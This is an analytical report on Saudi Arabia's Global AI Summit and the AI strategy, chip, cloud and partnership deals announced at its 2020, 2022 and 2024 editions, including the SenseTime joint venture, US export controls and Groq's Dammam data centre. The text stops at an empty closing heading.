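# Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit (GAIN) and its AI chip, cloud and partnership deals

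## The summit's host and the first edition in 2020

The Global AI Summit (GAIN) is a conference on artificial intelligence that the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, held in Riyadh in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Ministers, executives and researchers speak there, and Saudi state bodies use it to announce policy and sign agreements with foreign technology companies. The fourth edition has moved from September 2026 to September 2027. HUMAIN, a company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, is now responsible for the state's biggest plans for AI data centres.

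King Salman created SDAIA by royal decree on 30 August 2019, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board. A 2020 press release on the business news site Zawya describes three arms of SDAIA. The National Data Management Office writes the rules on data. The National Information Center runs the government's data infrastructure and its cloud. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) carries out the AI strategy. Foreign vendors therefore have good reason to attend the summit, because its host also regulates data and operates much of the government's computing.

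SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) helps explain why the state announces technology deals at its own conference. The first of its six objectives is to make the kingdom a "global hub" for data and AI, and it presents the summit as a means to that end. It also lists such events among the country's advantages because they "would place KSA on the map". The strategy relies on foreign investment, and on partnerships with large companies for AI platforms that Saudi firms and agencies could use. A public signing with a well-known company suggests to other investors that the plan is serious, and it requires very little of either signatory.

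It commits the parties to little because the usual document is a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which records that they intend to work together. Unlike a contract, an MoU usually binds neither party to buy, build or pay for anything, though housekeeping clauses such as confidentiality can be binding. Mishari Almishari, deputy director of Saudi Arabia's National Information Center, described the 2020 signings in much this way. He said in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI* (2020) that clear work procedures had to come "before we reach the phase of agreements".

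Much of what Saudi Arabia has since sought from foreign companies is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Its wider aim is sovereign AI, which means having AI computing, data and models under its own control and on its own soil. A data centre in Riyadh that runs a foreign company's software on foreign chips meets only part of that aim, because the foreign supplier keeps some of the control. A report by Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture called the kingdom a leading case study in sovereign AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia strengthens position among leading AI nations* (2026), but Microsoft has a stake in the Saudi approach as a supplier. It said in February 2026 that customers could use its new Saudi data centre region from the fourth quarter, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions* noted.

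### The strategy and its targets

SDAIA planned the first edition for March 2020. The pandemic pushed it back to 21 and 22 October and moved nearly all of it online, though some guests gathered in Riyadh. Almishari put the virtual audience at over 12,000, with more than 60 speakers. The theme was "AI for the Good of Humanity".

The main event of the first day was the launch of the National Strategy for Data and AI, which has three phases. Until 2025 the state would apply AI to the needs of Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. By 2030 it would build an advantage in a few niches, and the country would become a leading user and exporter of AI only after that. *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, the official launch release on Business Wire, brought the last phase forward and promised global leadership by 2030.

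Four of the targets for 2030 got most of the attention: a place among the top 15 countries in AI, 20,000 data and AI specialists and experts, about $20 billion of investment, and 300 start-ups. Wamda (2020), a site that covers Middle Eastern start-ups, reported that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, gave all four at the summit. The strategy document lists the last three but not the top-15 place. It instead lists a top-10 place for open data and a top-20 place for peer-reviewed publications.

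Neither Wamda's report of Alghamdi's speech nor the summary of the strategy in the business magazine MEED tied the top-15 aim to a particular index, so whether Saudi Arabia has met it depends on the index chosen. On the Global AI Index, which the British company Tortoise Media compiles, the kingdom rose 17 places to 14th in September 2024, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024). By that measure, it reached the target six years early. The Saudi communications ministry still gave the rank as 14th in August 2026, in MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026). The kingdom also met the target on the Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index for 2025, at 15th, but not on the Stanford AI Index for 2025, at 19th, according to Joudah's *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development* (2026). The third place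 in that headline is SDAIA's claim and covers only one component, leading AI models. A fifth place that circulated in December 2025 is also a partial score, for growth in the AI sector, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations* (2025).

The Tortoise result also calls for a little caution, because Saudi Arabia came first in the index's category for government strategy. Having a plan therefore contributed to the score officials now use to judge it. Tortoise told Arab News that the authorities should consider investing in talent and in the operating environment.

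The strategy's training targets were about 15,000 specialists, defined as graduates of the field, and about 5,000 experts, who work on innovation. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI* reports that in mid-2026 SDAIA counted 14,495 specialists and experts among the 1,563,983 people who had gone through its programmes. That is 72 per cent of the combined target, with a little over half the decade gone. An earlier SDAIA count, in Middle East AI News' *SDAIA trains 779,000 in data & AI skills*, had 9,775 specialists but only 260 "scientists and experts", about a twentieth of the target for experts. The strategy's target is also for specialists "in workforce", whereas SDAIA counts people it has trained, some of whom may not work in AI.

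The investment target is SAR 75 billion ($20 billion), made up of SAR 30 billion from abroad and SAR 45 billion from local sources. The nearest official figure is the ministry's "exceeding SAR56.2 billion" (about $15 billion) for data centres and digital infrastructure. That figure can include networks that have little to do with AI, and it leaves out investment in AI software companies. Those companies raised $9.1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, but adding the two sums could count some money twice, and neither separates foreign from local investors. The World Bank puts the kingdom in the top ten for private AI investment, according to MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026). The ranking is encouraging but gives no amount to compare with the target. Saudi Arabia may well be on course to meet the target, but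 the published figures do not prove it.

The available statistic for start-ups matches the target even less closely. Alghamdi's target was 300 active start-ups, but the statistic counts commercial registrations, which only permit companies to trade in a field. AI registrations reached 14,585 in 2024, and companies added more than 5,000 in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI company registrations triple in four years*.

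The strategy's list of targets sets no figure for chips, data centres or computing power, and the strategy mentions only "a robust digital infrastructure". Data centre capacity in the kingdom nevertheless rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to more than 467 in the first quarter of 2026, according to MCIT. (Megawatts measure the electricity a site can draw, which is how the industry usually measures size.) Hexagon, a government data centre in Riyadh that opened in early 2026, has an advertised capacity of 480 megawatts, more than the ministry's approximate total for the whole country. Presumably the advertised figure is for the finished site, while the ministry counts only what is already running.

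### Three memoranda

On the second day SDAIA signed MoUs with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and IBM. It also signed one with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, on AI for sustainable development, though the company deals got more press coverage.

**Alibaba Cloud**, the cloud arm of the Chinese group Alibaba, agreed to work with SDAIA on "smart cities", in which software uses city data to manage services such as traffic and energy. The two would jointly develop tools for safety and security, mobility, urban planning, energy, education and health, using Alibaba Cloud's AI platform. SDAIA's release is imprecise: it ends that list with "etc." and gives no sum, deadline or first project. It also doesn't specify who would own the resulting systems or where the city data would be stored. The storage location matters because the Saudi state wants control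 over its data.

In late December 2020, two months after the summit, the telecoms operator STC and the venture fund eWTP Arabia Capital said they would partner with Alibaba Cloud to offer public cloud services in Saudi Arabia, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia to become MENA hub for cloud computing technologies* (2020). Alibaba committed up to $500 million over five years, according to Qu in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The partners set up a joint venture, the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, with $238 million in capital, according to Wamda's *STC, Alibaba to launch Alibaba Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2022). The venture opened two data centres in Riyadh in June 2022. Alibaba Cloud was still operating in the kingdom in August 2026, according to the communications ministry.

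No link between these developments and the MoU is documented, though the timing makes some connection plausible. Arab News' *Saudi Cloud Computing Co. launches services as Riyadh becomes hub* (2022) names five partners in the venture: the Saudi Information Technology Company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, STC, eWTP Arabia Capital and Alibaba Cloud. SDAIA is not among them, and the article does not mention the 2020 signing. The venture rents out general computing and storage to sectors such as retail and financial technology, while the MoU concerned AI for running cities. No one has tied any documented result from the smart-city tools to the MoU.

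**Huawei**, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, agreed to help the NCAI with a national programme to develop AI skills. Huawei's firmest promise was to support the training of Saudi AI engineers and students. It would also help with Arabic-language AI, including software that recognises Arabic characters. Majid Altuwaijri, who headed the NCAI, argued that nearly 400 million people speak Arabic and that AI serves them badly (Sharma, *Saudi Arabia signs deals with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei*).

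The rest of the MoU was more tentative. According to MEED's summary of the terms, the NCAI and Huawei would "explore" a platform for adapting technology to local use and a scheme to train university students, researchers and developers. The published descriptions give no budget or number of trainees. The only large sum in the coverage is the $100 billion that Charles Yang, Huawei's president for the Middle East, said the company would spend on 5G, AI and cloud over five years. That plan covered Huawei's whole business and was not specific to Saudi Arabia or part of the MoU.

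The results of the Huawei MoU are hard to trace. SDAIA's training totals do not show how many people, if any, Huawei taught. SDAIA later developed ALLaM, an Arabic large language model that meets part of the need Altuwaijri described, but there is no documented link between the model and the MoU. Huawei signed another agreement at the 2024 summit.

**IBM**'s MoU was the vaguest of the three. SDAIA wanted the company's help with training and with developing "real use cases" of AI in health, energy and other sectors, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia signs strategic MoUs with three technology giants on AI* (2020). Altuwaijri expected his best people to work with IBM researchers on new products, which he did not name. Ritika Gunnar, an IBM vice president, played down the MoU, telling Sharma it was "just an extension of our already strong ties with the kingdom".

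USSBC's *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba, and Huawei on AI* (2020), a U.S.-Saudi Business Council bulletin published within a week of the deal, connected IBM's MoU directly to the target of 20,000 trained people and said it would help the kingdom "sponsor and support emerging companies and new incubators". Altuwaijri had connected the training target to all three company pacts, not IBM's in particular. The words about incubators come from Alghamdi, who was talking about the ITU when Arab News quoted him. The published accounts of the IBM MoU itself mention neither a trainee quota nor support for start-ups.

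IBM also signed again at the 2024 edition. No health or energy system or group of trainees from the years between has a documented connection to the 2020 MoU. Some of the work may have gone ahead under the older ties Gunnar mentioned, in which case the MoU would have added little.

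## The 2022 edition and the joint venture with SenseTime

The second edition was held in Riyadh from 13 to 15 September 2022, this time mostly in person. About 10,000 people from 90 countries attended, and more than 40 agreements were signed, according to Saudi Gazette's *AI Global Summit concludes in Riyadh with over 10,000 participants* (2022). The closing release from the organiser, SDAIA, *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022), put attendance at more than 15,000, perhaps because it included people who watched online. The agreements included both partnerships and MoUs, and several were between Saudi bodies.

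On the opening day, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) announced a 776 million riyal investment in a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese company that makes software for interpreting images, including facial recognition. It was the deal with the largest stated sum for a single company. SCAI belonged to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and was already a partner in Alibaba Cloud's Saudi venture.

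At the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar, 776 million riyals is about $207 million. Some reports, including Arab News' *Saudi PIF’s SCAI to invest $776m to boost AI in Kingdom* (2022), mistakenly gave the amount as $776 million, almost four times the correct figure.

SCAI (2022) said the partners would develop products for smart cities, business intelligence, healthcare and education. They would also adapt SenseTime's image-recognition platform for use in the kingdom, so that new intellectual property could be created there. A planned AI laboratory would do research and let young Saudi data scientists learn from SenseTime's experience. SCAI also promised skilled jobs for Saudis, but did not say how many or when the laboratory would open.

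### A contract from the year before

SenseTime and a Saudi sovereign wealth fund had signed the joint venture agreement almost a year before the summit, on 22 September 2021, according to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*. The report doesn't name the fund, but SenseTime elsewhere calls the company, SenseTime MEA, its joint venture with PIF. *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime Partners With Saudi Arabia’s SCAI* (Liao, 2022) also dates the company's formation to the end of 2021. SCAI's part in the venture was new at the summit.

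Unlike the 2020 MoUs with Chinese companies, this agreement required the Saudi fund to pay. A SenseTime subsidiary took 51 ordinary shares and the fund took 49 preferred shares. Of the $207 million announced in Riyadh, the fund was to pay $155 million first and the other $52 million, a quarter of the total, once certain conditions were met. SenseTime has not specified those conditions.

The fund probably paid the $155 million before the summit opened. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* valued the preferred shares at 988 million yuan at the end of 2021, or about $155 million at the time. The fund does not seem to have paid the $52 million. SenseTime received no further payment in 2025 and valued the shares at 1.23 billion yuan, or about $174 million, at the end of that year. These values are estimates, not records of payments, but another $52 million would normally have raised the value further.

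The fund can convert its preferred shares into ordinary shares at any time. It also has a put option that lets it make SenseTime buy the shares back if certain events occur, in which case it gets a preferential dividend of 8 per cent. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Biometric Update's *SenseTime wins deals in Saudi Arabia in return for investment*, one such event is the venture's failure to find a buyer or list its shares within seven years. If that period began at signing, it ends in September 2028.

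The investment is a bit like a loan, since SenseTime may have to give the money back if the venture disappoints. But SenseTime holds the majority of the shares and treats the venture as its subsidiary. The kingdom protected its money better than its claim to the technology, which is odd for a country that wants sovereign AI.

SenseTime had good reasons to accept these terms. Liao reported that its revenue fell 14 per cent in the first half of 2022, to 1.42 billion yuan, and that it lost 3.2 billion yuan. The company blamed Covid-19 lockdowns, which had delayed smart-city projects in China. Saudi Arabia was planning new cities and had money to spend on them. According to the Financial Times, Chinese technology companies were investing in Saudi joint ventures to qualify for contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A venture capitalist told the newspaper that Chinese companies were more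 willing than European or American ones to transfer intellectual property.

### What the US restrictions covered

When SenseTime signed the joint venture agreement, it was already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. The department had added it in October 2019, citing the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. In December 2021, less than three months after the agreement, the US Treasury added SenseTime to a separate list of Chinese companies in which Americans may not invest. SenseTime has denied the allegations behind the listings.

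The Treasury's decision came just as SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong, and the company had to delay the sale by several days. According to *SenseTime’s Hong Kong IPO could be a boon* (Lau, 2021), US allegations of ties to state security agencies had already held back other Chinese AI companies that wanted to list.

The US restrictions did not stop a Saudi company from going into business with SenseTime. The Treasury's ban applies to Americans who trade SenseTime's public shares, but the Saudi fund is not American and bought unlisted shares in a subsidiary. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods to the companies on it, but does not bar foreigners from investing in those companies or buying their software.

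The Entity List did limit what a Saudi partner could hand over. US export controls apply to American chips and software anywhere in the world, so a Saudi company could break US law by passing them to the listed business without a licence. The joint venture was a separate company, and the listing did not automatically extend to subsidiaries at the time, but suppliers still had to make sure their goods would not end up with the parent.

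From October 2023, US rules required a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated. SenseTime MEA would have needed such a licence for its Saudi data centres, which gave it a strong reason to look for Chinese chips.

### What the venture built and who owns it

SenseTime won a contract with Neom, the Saudi megaproject on the Red Sea coast, according to Biometric Update. The joint venture signed an MoU with Mawhiba, a Saudi programme for gifted students, to provide online AI training, and contributed to a project that uses AI to monitor coral reefs and wildlife in the Red Sea. Without published contract values or results, it is hard to judge how much the kingdom got for its $155 million.

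The closest equivalent to the promised laboratory came three years after the summit. On 11 November 2025, SenseTime MEA and King Saud University in Riyadh agreed to set up a joint AI Innovation Center, according to Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre* (2025). The centre is meant to help lecturers design courses, analyse classes afterwards and connect students with research projects. SenseTime did not present it as the laboratory announced in 2022, though the two have much the same purpose.

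SenseTime MEA was also building a cluster of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to serve the centre and paying clients. By the time of its annual report for 2025, SenseTime had launched what it called "China's first overseas domestic computing cluster in Saudi Arabia". "Domestic" presumably refers to Chinese technology. Taibo's *SenseTime will establish an Artificial Intelligence Joint Innovation Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that the chips were made in China, though SenseTime has not named the model or said how many there are. It has also described its overseas expansion as "asset-light", which suggests someone else may own much of the hardware.

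The venture began as a way to bring image-recognition software to Saudi cities, but it now also sells computing power from a cluster that neither SCAI nor SenseTime mentioned in 2022. Without a figure for the cluster's capacity, outsiders cannot tell whether it matters to the kingdom's overall supply of compute.

SCAI (2025) announced that it had become part of HUMAIN, PIF's newer AI company. PIF and the state oil company Aramco confirmed the transfer in a joint statement in October 2025.

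It is less clear who now holds the 49 preferred shares. Middle East AI News wrote that PIF had invested through SCAI; if so, HUMAIN may now hold them. But SenseTime's annual report for 2025 still names the sovereign wealth fund as the holder, and its November 2025 statement calls the venture a partnership with PIF. Either way, the shares ultimately belong largely or wholly to PIF, and SenseTime keeps its 51. The difference could still matter to HUMAIN, which needs US licences for its chips and might not want a direct stake in a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List.

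### Aramco's Global AI Corridor

Aramco announced a programme with an even bigger price tag, though it was not an investment in a single company. Carrington (2022), in *SCAI invests in $207 SenseTime JV; Aramco's $250m Global AI Corridor*, put the cost of the Aramco Global AI Corridor at $250 million and listed four parts:

- an "AI Delivery Factory";
- an academy;
- a "venturing studio";
- research and development laboratories.

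Judging by their names, the factory would build AI systems for industry and the studio would help create start-ups. Aramco's own account, republished in Aramco ExPats' *Aramco Launches AI Corridor at Global AI Summit*, describes similar aims for the corridor, which would develop AI for Aramco and the kingdom, turn inventions into commercial products, train people and support young companies. A centre of excellence would help run the programmes.

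In that account, Aramco described the corridor as a partnership with private industry but named no partners. It also did not give the $250 million figure, a schedule or a split between the four parts, so it is unclear whether the sum was an approved budget or an ambition, and how much of it Aramco would pay.

No published results can be traced to the corridor by name. Aramco later invested heavily in AI, including in a data centre with chips from the US company Groq, but that project has no known connection to the 2022 programme. Some of the corridor's work may have continued under other names. In October 2025 Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet to contribute AI assets and staff to HUMAIN in return for a minority stake. It did not specify which ones, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*, so the deal does not show what became of the corridor.

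### Training, principles and a few chips

The main training promise was Elevate, a free programme that Google Cloud and SDAIA launched to train 25,000 women over five years, mainly in emerging markets. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Summit* described a four-month course that would prepare women for jobs in cloud architecture, data engineering and machine learning. The pledge was firmer than Huawei's training promise in 2020 because it had both a number and a 2027 deadline. However, the target covers women from many countries, so meeting it might not do much for the Saudi workforce.

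SDAIA also published its AI Ethics Principles, which PR Newswire's *The 2022 Global AI Summit Begins* (2022) described as a practical guide for AI developers. The principles were meant to apply from a system's design through to its use. They were not legally binding, but they could influence Saudi agencies, especially since SDAIA regulates data.

Ministers from the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of mostly Middle Eastern and African states that includes Saudi Arabia, signed the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration. Its seven themes include fairness, climate change and closing the digital divide. Members were supposed to improve their digital infrastructure, write ethical guidelines and teach people about AI. The published summaries include no budget, no deadline and no penalty for members that fail to act.

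Some of the partners from 2020 returned with more specific plans. The ITU agreed to develop a framework for measuring how ready countries are for AI, with funding from SDAIA. IBM signed an agreement with SDAIA and the energy ministry, under which the first project was to use AI to detect and map carbon emissions across the country. The US oil services company Halliburton signed an MoU on AI for oil and gas. SDAIA and the health ministry showed a prototype for detecting breast cancer, and SDAIA and SCAI presented speech-to-text software.

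Only one of the 16 summit announcements that Carrington listed dealt mainly with computing hardware. It was an MoU between SCAI and Tahakom, a Saudi technology and security company, to develop AI infrastructure and supercomputing. Both parties were Saudi, and the announcement named no chip supplier. Other projects would also have needed computing power, but their organisers apparently expected to find it without a specific deal. That was a reasonable assumption in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and demand for AI chips took off.

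## The 2024 edition and the search for AI chips

The third edition, from 10 to 12 September 2024, was the largest. SDAIA's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (2024) reported more than 30,000 delegates and over 80 agreements and MoUs, about twice as many of each as in 2022. This time several companies announced chip deals, but only the US government could settle the biggest question about chips.

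### US licences and Chinese guests

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department had required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended this requirement to dozens more destinations from 17 November 2023 to stop China from getting the chips through other countries. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed Saudi Arabia among these destinations.

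Under the rule, officials were to presume that they would approve a sale to a Saudi buyer, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Approval was harder to get in practice. Semafor's *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024) reported that Washington had curtailed shipments earlier that year, fearing that Saudi Arabia's close ties with China could give Chinese organisations access to the chips or to valuable AI secrets. The Commerce Department told Semafor that the departments of State, Defense and Energy also had a say in its policy, so an application could stall at any of several departments.

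Saudi buyers had placed some orders before the rule. In 2023 Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported that King Abdullah University of Science and Technology had bought at least 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $40,000 each, or some $120 million. The university expected them by the end of the year, so the rule may have affected the last deliveries.

At the summit, Abdulrahman Tariq Habib, deputy chief executive of SDAIA's strategy management office, told CNBC he expected access to Nvidia's high-performance chips "within the next year", according to Newsio's *Saudi Arabia expects to get access to Nvidia's high performance chips* (2024). *Saudi Arabia to purchase Nvidia's high-end chips in 2025* (Tsai and Chen) gave the H200, Nvidia's best chip on the market at the time, as an example. In November 2025, about two months after the end of the period Habib had forecast,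 Fortune (2025) reported an approval covering tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

SDAIA employees told Semafor that the country was working to meet US security demands, which meant keeping some distance from China. A returning participant noticed a smaller Chinese presence than before, and few Chinese companies besides Huawei and Alibaba had stands. People familiar with Saudi policy said the government had limited its dealings with Chinese firms but was keeping them as an option in case the US refused to supply its best chips. One visitor's impression and a few anonymous sources are weak evidence of a shift away from China, but the main hardware announcements also suggest one, since all the chip suppliers they named were American or South Korean.

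Huawei nevertheless signed an MoU with SDAIA on the second day. The MoU covered a training programme in AI and communications technology and a joint campaign to introduce AI to the public, according to SDAIA's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity Continues* (2024). The head of SDAIA's capacity-building sector signed for the Saudi side (Cheng, *Saudi Arabia, Huawei sign MOU to train, develop talent*, 2024). The plan is much like the skills programme that Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia partners with Huawei in AI capability development* (2020) described. Huawei also signed an MoU with the Saudi mapping authority to explore a project called KSA MapGPT, according to Zawya. Neither agreement, as described, involved supplying AI chips.

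The kingdom seems to have turned to American suppliers for its most advanced chips while still working with Chinese companies in other areas. The SenseTime joint venture continued, and Fortune noted in late 2025 that Aramco was open about using models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor report, thought that even if Riyadh accepted US restrictions, Washington would also worry about American know-how passing to a country that wants to depend less on foreign technology. In his view, the US had already come to regret letting that happen with China.

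### SDAIA's 5,000 Nvidia GPUs

At the summit, SDAIA announced plans to expand its existing Nvidia supercomputer, a DGX SuperPOD, which links many GPUs so that they work as one machine. SDAIA (2024) said the system would "eventually grow to over 5,000 GPUs", including chips from Nvidia's upcoming Blackwell generation, and would become one of the largest high-performance data centres in the Middle East and North Africa. SDAIA gave no date or price and did not mention the export licences Nvidia needed to ship the Blackwell chips.

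The software part of the deal was easier to deliver because little of it had to wait for a bigger supercomputer. Nvidia would provide tools for training language models, running them and limiting their output, so that developers could build applications with ALLaM, SDAIA's Arabic model.

The two announced the hardware plan again in May 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Riyadh. NVIDIA (2025) said they would deploy "up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs" in a "sovereign AI factory", the company's term for a large AI data centre under national control. They would also work on smart cities and train government and university scientists and engineers.

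In 2024, SDAIA expected to have more than 5,000 GPUs, apparently counting the ones it already had. The 2025 figure of 5,000 was a maximum for new chips, so a much smaller delivery would still fit the wording.

That November, the US approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to HUMAIN, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. There seems to be no public record of a licence for SDAIA's 5,000, or of their installation. SDAIA may have received some without announcing it, since governments don't always disclose what is in their data centres. Or HUMAIN's much larger order may have made the plan less urgent.

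### Groq's data centre in Dammam

Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology subsidiary, made much more progress with Groq, a Californian chip company. The two had already signed an MoU in March 2024 at LEAP, a separate technology conference. On 12 September they announced plans to build what they called the world's largest data centre for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

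Groq designed its chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), for inference. According to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*, LPUs could replace Nvidia's chips for inference but not for training, so the kingdom would still need GPUs to develop its own large models. The site was to open by the end of 2024 with 19,000 LPUs, and the partners were considering 200,000 later. Aramco would cover the cost, which Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, estimated at a nine-figure dollar sum. Ross did not expect US export restrictions to be an obstacle. He said Groq had been open with the Commerce Department about its Saudi plans and had chosen not to sell to Chinese firms.

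The companies measured the site's planned output in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. According to MEED, Ross told the summit that Groq's LPU had recently reached a record 534 tokens a second.

The targets for the Saudi site are hard to reconcile. In its joint release with Aramco Digital, Groq (2024) promised "billions of tokens per day" by the end of 2024 and hundreds of billions by 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024) gave targets of 5.28 million tokens a second by the end of 2024 and 53 million by 2025. The newspaper's 2024 target equals about 456 billion tokens a day, which is already in the range the companies promised for 2025. Ross later gave a target of 25 million a second by the end of March 2025, according to Middle East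 AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

| Target date | Source | Target as announced | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Groq | billions a day | billions |
| End of 2024 | Saudi Gazette | 5.28 million a second | 456 billion |
| March 2025 | Middle East AI News | 25 million a second | 2.2 trillion |
| 2025 | Groq | hundreds of billions a day | hundreds of billions |
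| 2025 | Saudi Gazette | 53 million a second | 4.6 trillion |
| None given | Middle East AI News | 1 billion a second | 86 trillion |

The figures may differ because they measure different things. Saudi Gazette's second target is ten times its first, and 200,000 LPUs is roughly ten times 19,000. Its figures may therefore be the hardware's maximum output, while "billions" a day may be a guess at how much customers would use. If so, 25 million tokens a second would have taken about 90,000 LPUs, unless Groq got much more output from each chip.

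The first phase was close to schedule. Groq flew hundreds of racks of equipment to Saudi Arabia in December 2024. Groq (2025) said it brought the cluster online in eight days. At LEAP in February 2025, the company announced that the site, in the eastern city of Dammam, was serving customers worldwide. Groq and Aramco executives demonstrated ALLaM running there live. The site had the promised 19,000 LPUs, though Groq does not seem to have published the cluster's measured output.

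Groq also announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia for more LPU infrastructure, but it is unclear whose money this was. Middle East AI News' report on the opening described it as a combined investment by Aramco and Groq, while its later article, *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*, attributed the commitment to Aramco Digital. If the sum included Groq's own spending, the Saudi side promised less than $1.5 billion.

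Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* reports that Groq forecast revenue of more than $2 billion for 2025 around the time of the Saudi deal, but later cut this to just over $500 million. According to Middle East AI News, The Information reported that Groq expected about $500 million from its Saudi data centre business and was trying to raise $300 million to $500 million to fulfil its Saudi contracts. If the reduced forecast and the Saudi revenue figure are both right, Groq expected nearly all its revenue that year to come from Saudi Arabia.

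According to the research firm Sacra, Groq attributed the lower forecast to a shortage of data centre capacity, which had pushed some revenue into 2026. The analyst Jon Peddie blamed delays in the $1.5 billion Saudi contract and the kingdom's imports of Nvidia and AMD chips. Both explanations could be right, since Groq could not have delivered chips on time to data centres that were not ready.

Groq soon gained another Saudi partner, HUMAIN. Groq announced that it was an official inference provider for HUMAIN, and in August 2025 the two companies offered OpenAI's new open models on Groq's chips, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's new models with Groq* (2025).

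In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff. *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq* put the price at about $20 billion, citing a person involved. Groq stayed independent and said GroqCloud, which sells computing from Dammam, would continue without interruption, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*.

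The Dammam site is probably still running. When Groq (2026) announced $650 million in new funding that June, it said it operated 13 data centres, including in the Middle East, which together processed "trillions" of tokens a week. It did not name Dammam. At 5.28 million tokens a second, Dammam alone could process about 3.2 trillion a week, so it either handles a large share of Groq's business or runs well below that rate.

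Groq plans to equip its existing data centres with its latest technology, including LPX, a new Nvidia system that incorporates Groq's designs. Jungco (2026) pointed out in *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal* that Nvidia now had a closer connection to the technology Groq relies on. Groq presumably appealed to Saudi Arabia partly as an alternative to Nvidia, but if Dammam gets LPX, its next chips will come from Nvidia. Groq has not said whether Dammam will get LPX, and there is no public sign of the 200,000 LPUs.

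### Aramco's other chip makers

Aramco also signed MoUs with four smaller competitors of Nvidia: Cerebras and SambaNova from California, and FuriosaAI and Rebellions from South Korea. Some reports treated the Cerebras MoU as an order. Merani (2024), in *Aramco to buy AI chips from Abu Dhabi fund-backed Cerebras*, wrote that Aramco would use Cerebras's CS-3 chips to build and run large language models. Data Center Dynamics said that Aramco would deploy CS-3 systems in its cloud business.

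Aramco was much more careful in its own release. It said the MoUs with Cerebras and FuriosaAI were "to explore collaboration" in supercomputing and AI. The one with SambaNova was to explore ways to speed up AI adoption across the kingdom, and the one with Rebellions concerned the "potential deployment" of its chips in Aramco's data centres. Neither Aramco nor the two reports gave a number of chips or a price. Aramco had not publicly committed to buying any CS-3s, though it may well have wanted them.

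Aramco had good reasons to talk to several suppliers. Nvidia had 95 per cent of the AI chip market, according to Merani, and it was unclear in Riyadh when its best products would arrive. Cerebras already had a customer in the Gulf, Inception, which told Merani's publication that its AI training had become dramatically faster on a Cerebras supercomputer. However, Inception was a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi company G42, which was also an investor in Cerebras.

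Buying from Cerebras or SambaNova might still have required a US licence. The US rules cover chips above certain performance levels, whoever makes them, and can apply to foreign chips made with American technology.

Aramco also announced an AI supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs at the summit, which would analyse geological data and drilling plans to help decide where to place wells. The US rules had clearly not kept every powerful Nvidia chip out of the kingdom, though Aramco did not name the model or say when it had bought the chips. Aramco also said that its wider strategy, which included the Global AI Corridor announced in 2022, had produced its first large language model, but it did not explain what the corridor had contributed.

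### Two clouds for ALLaM

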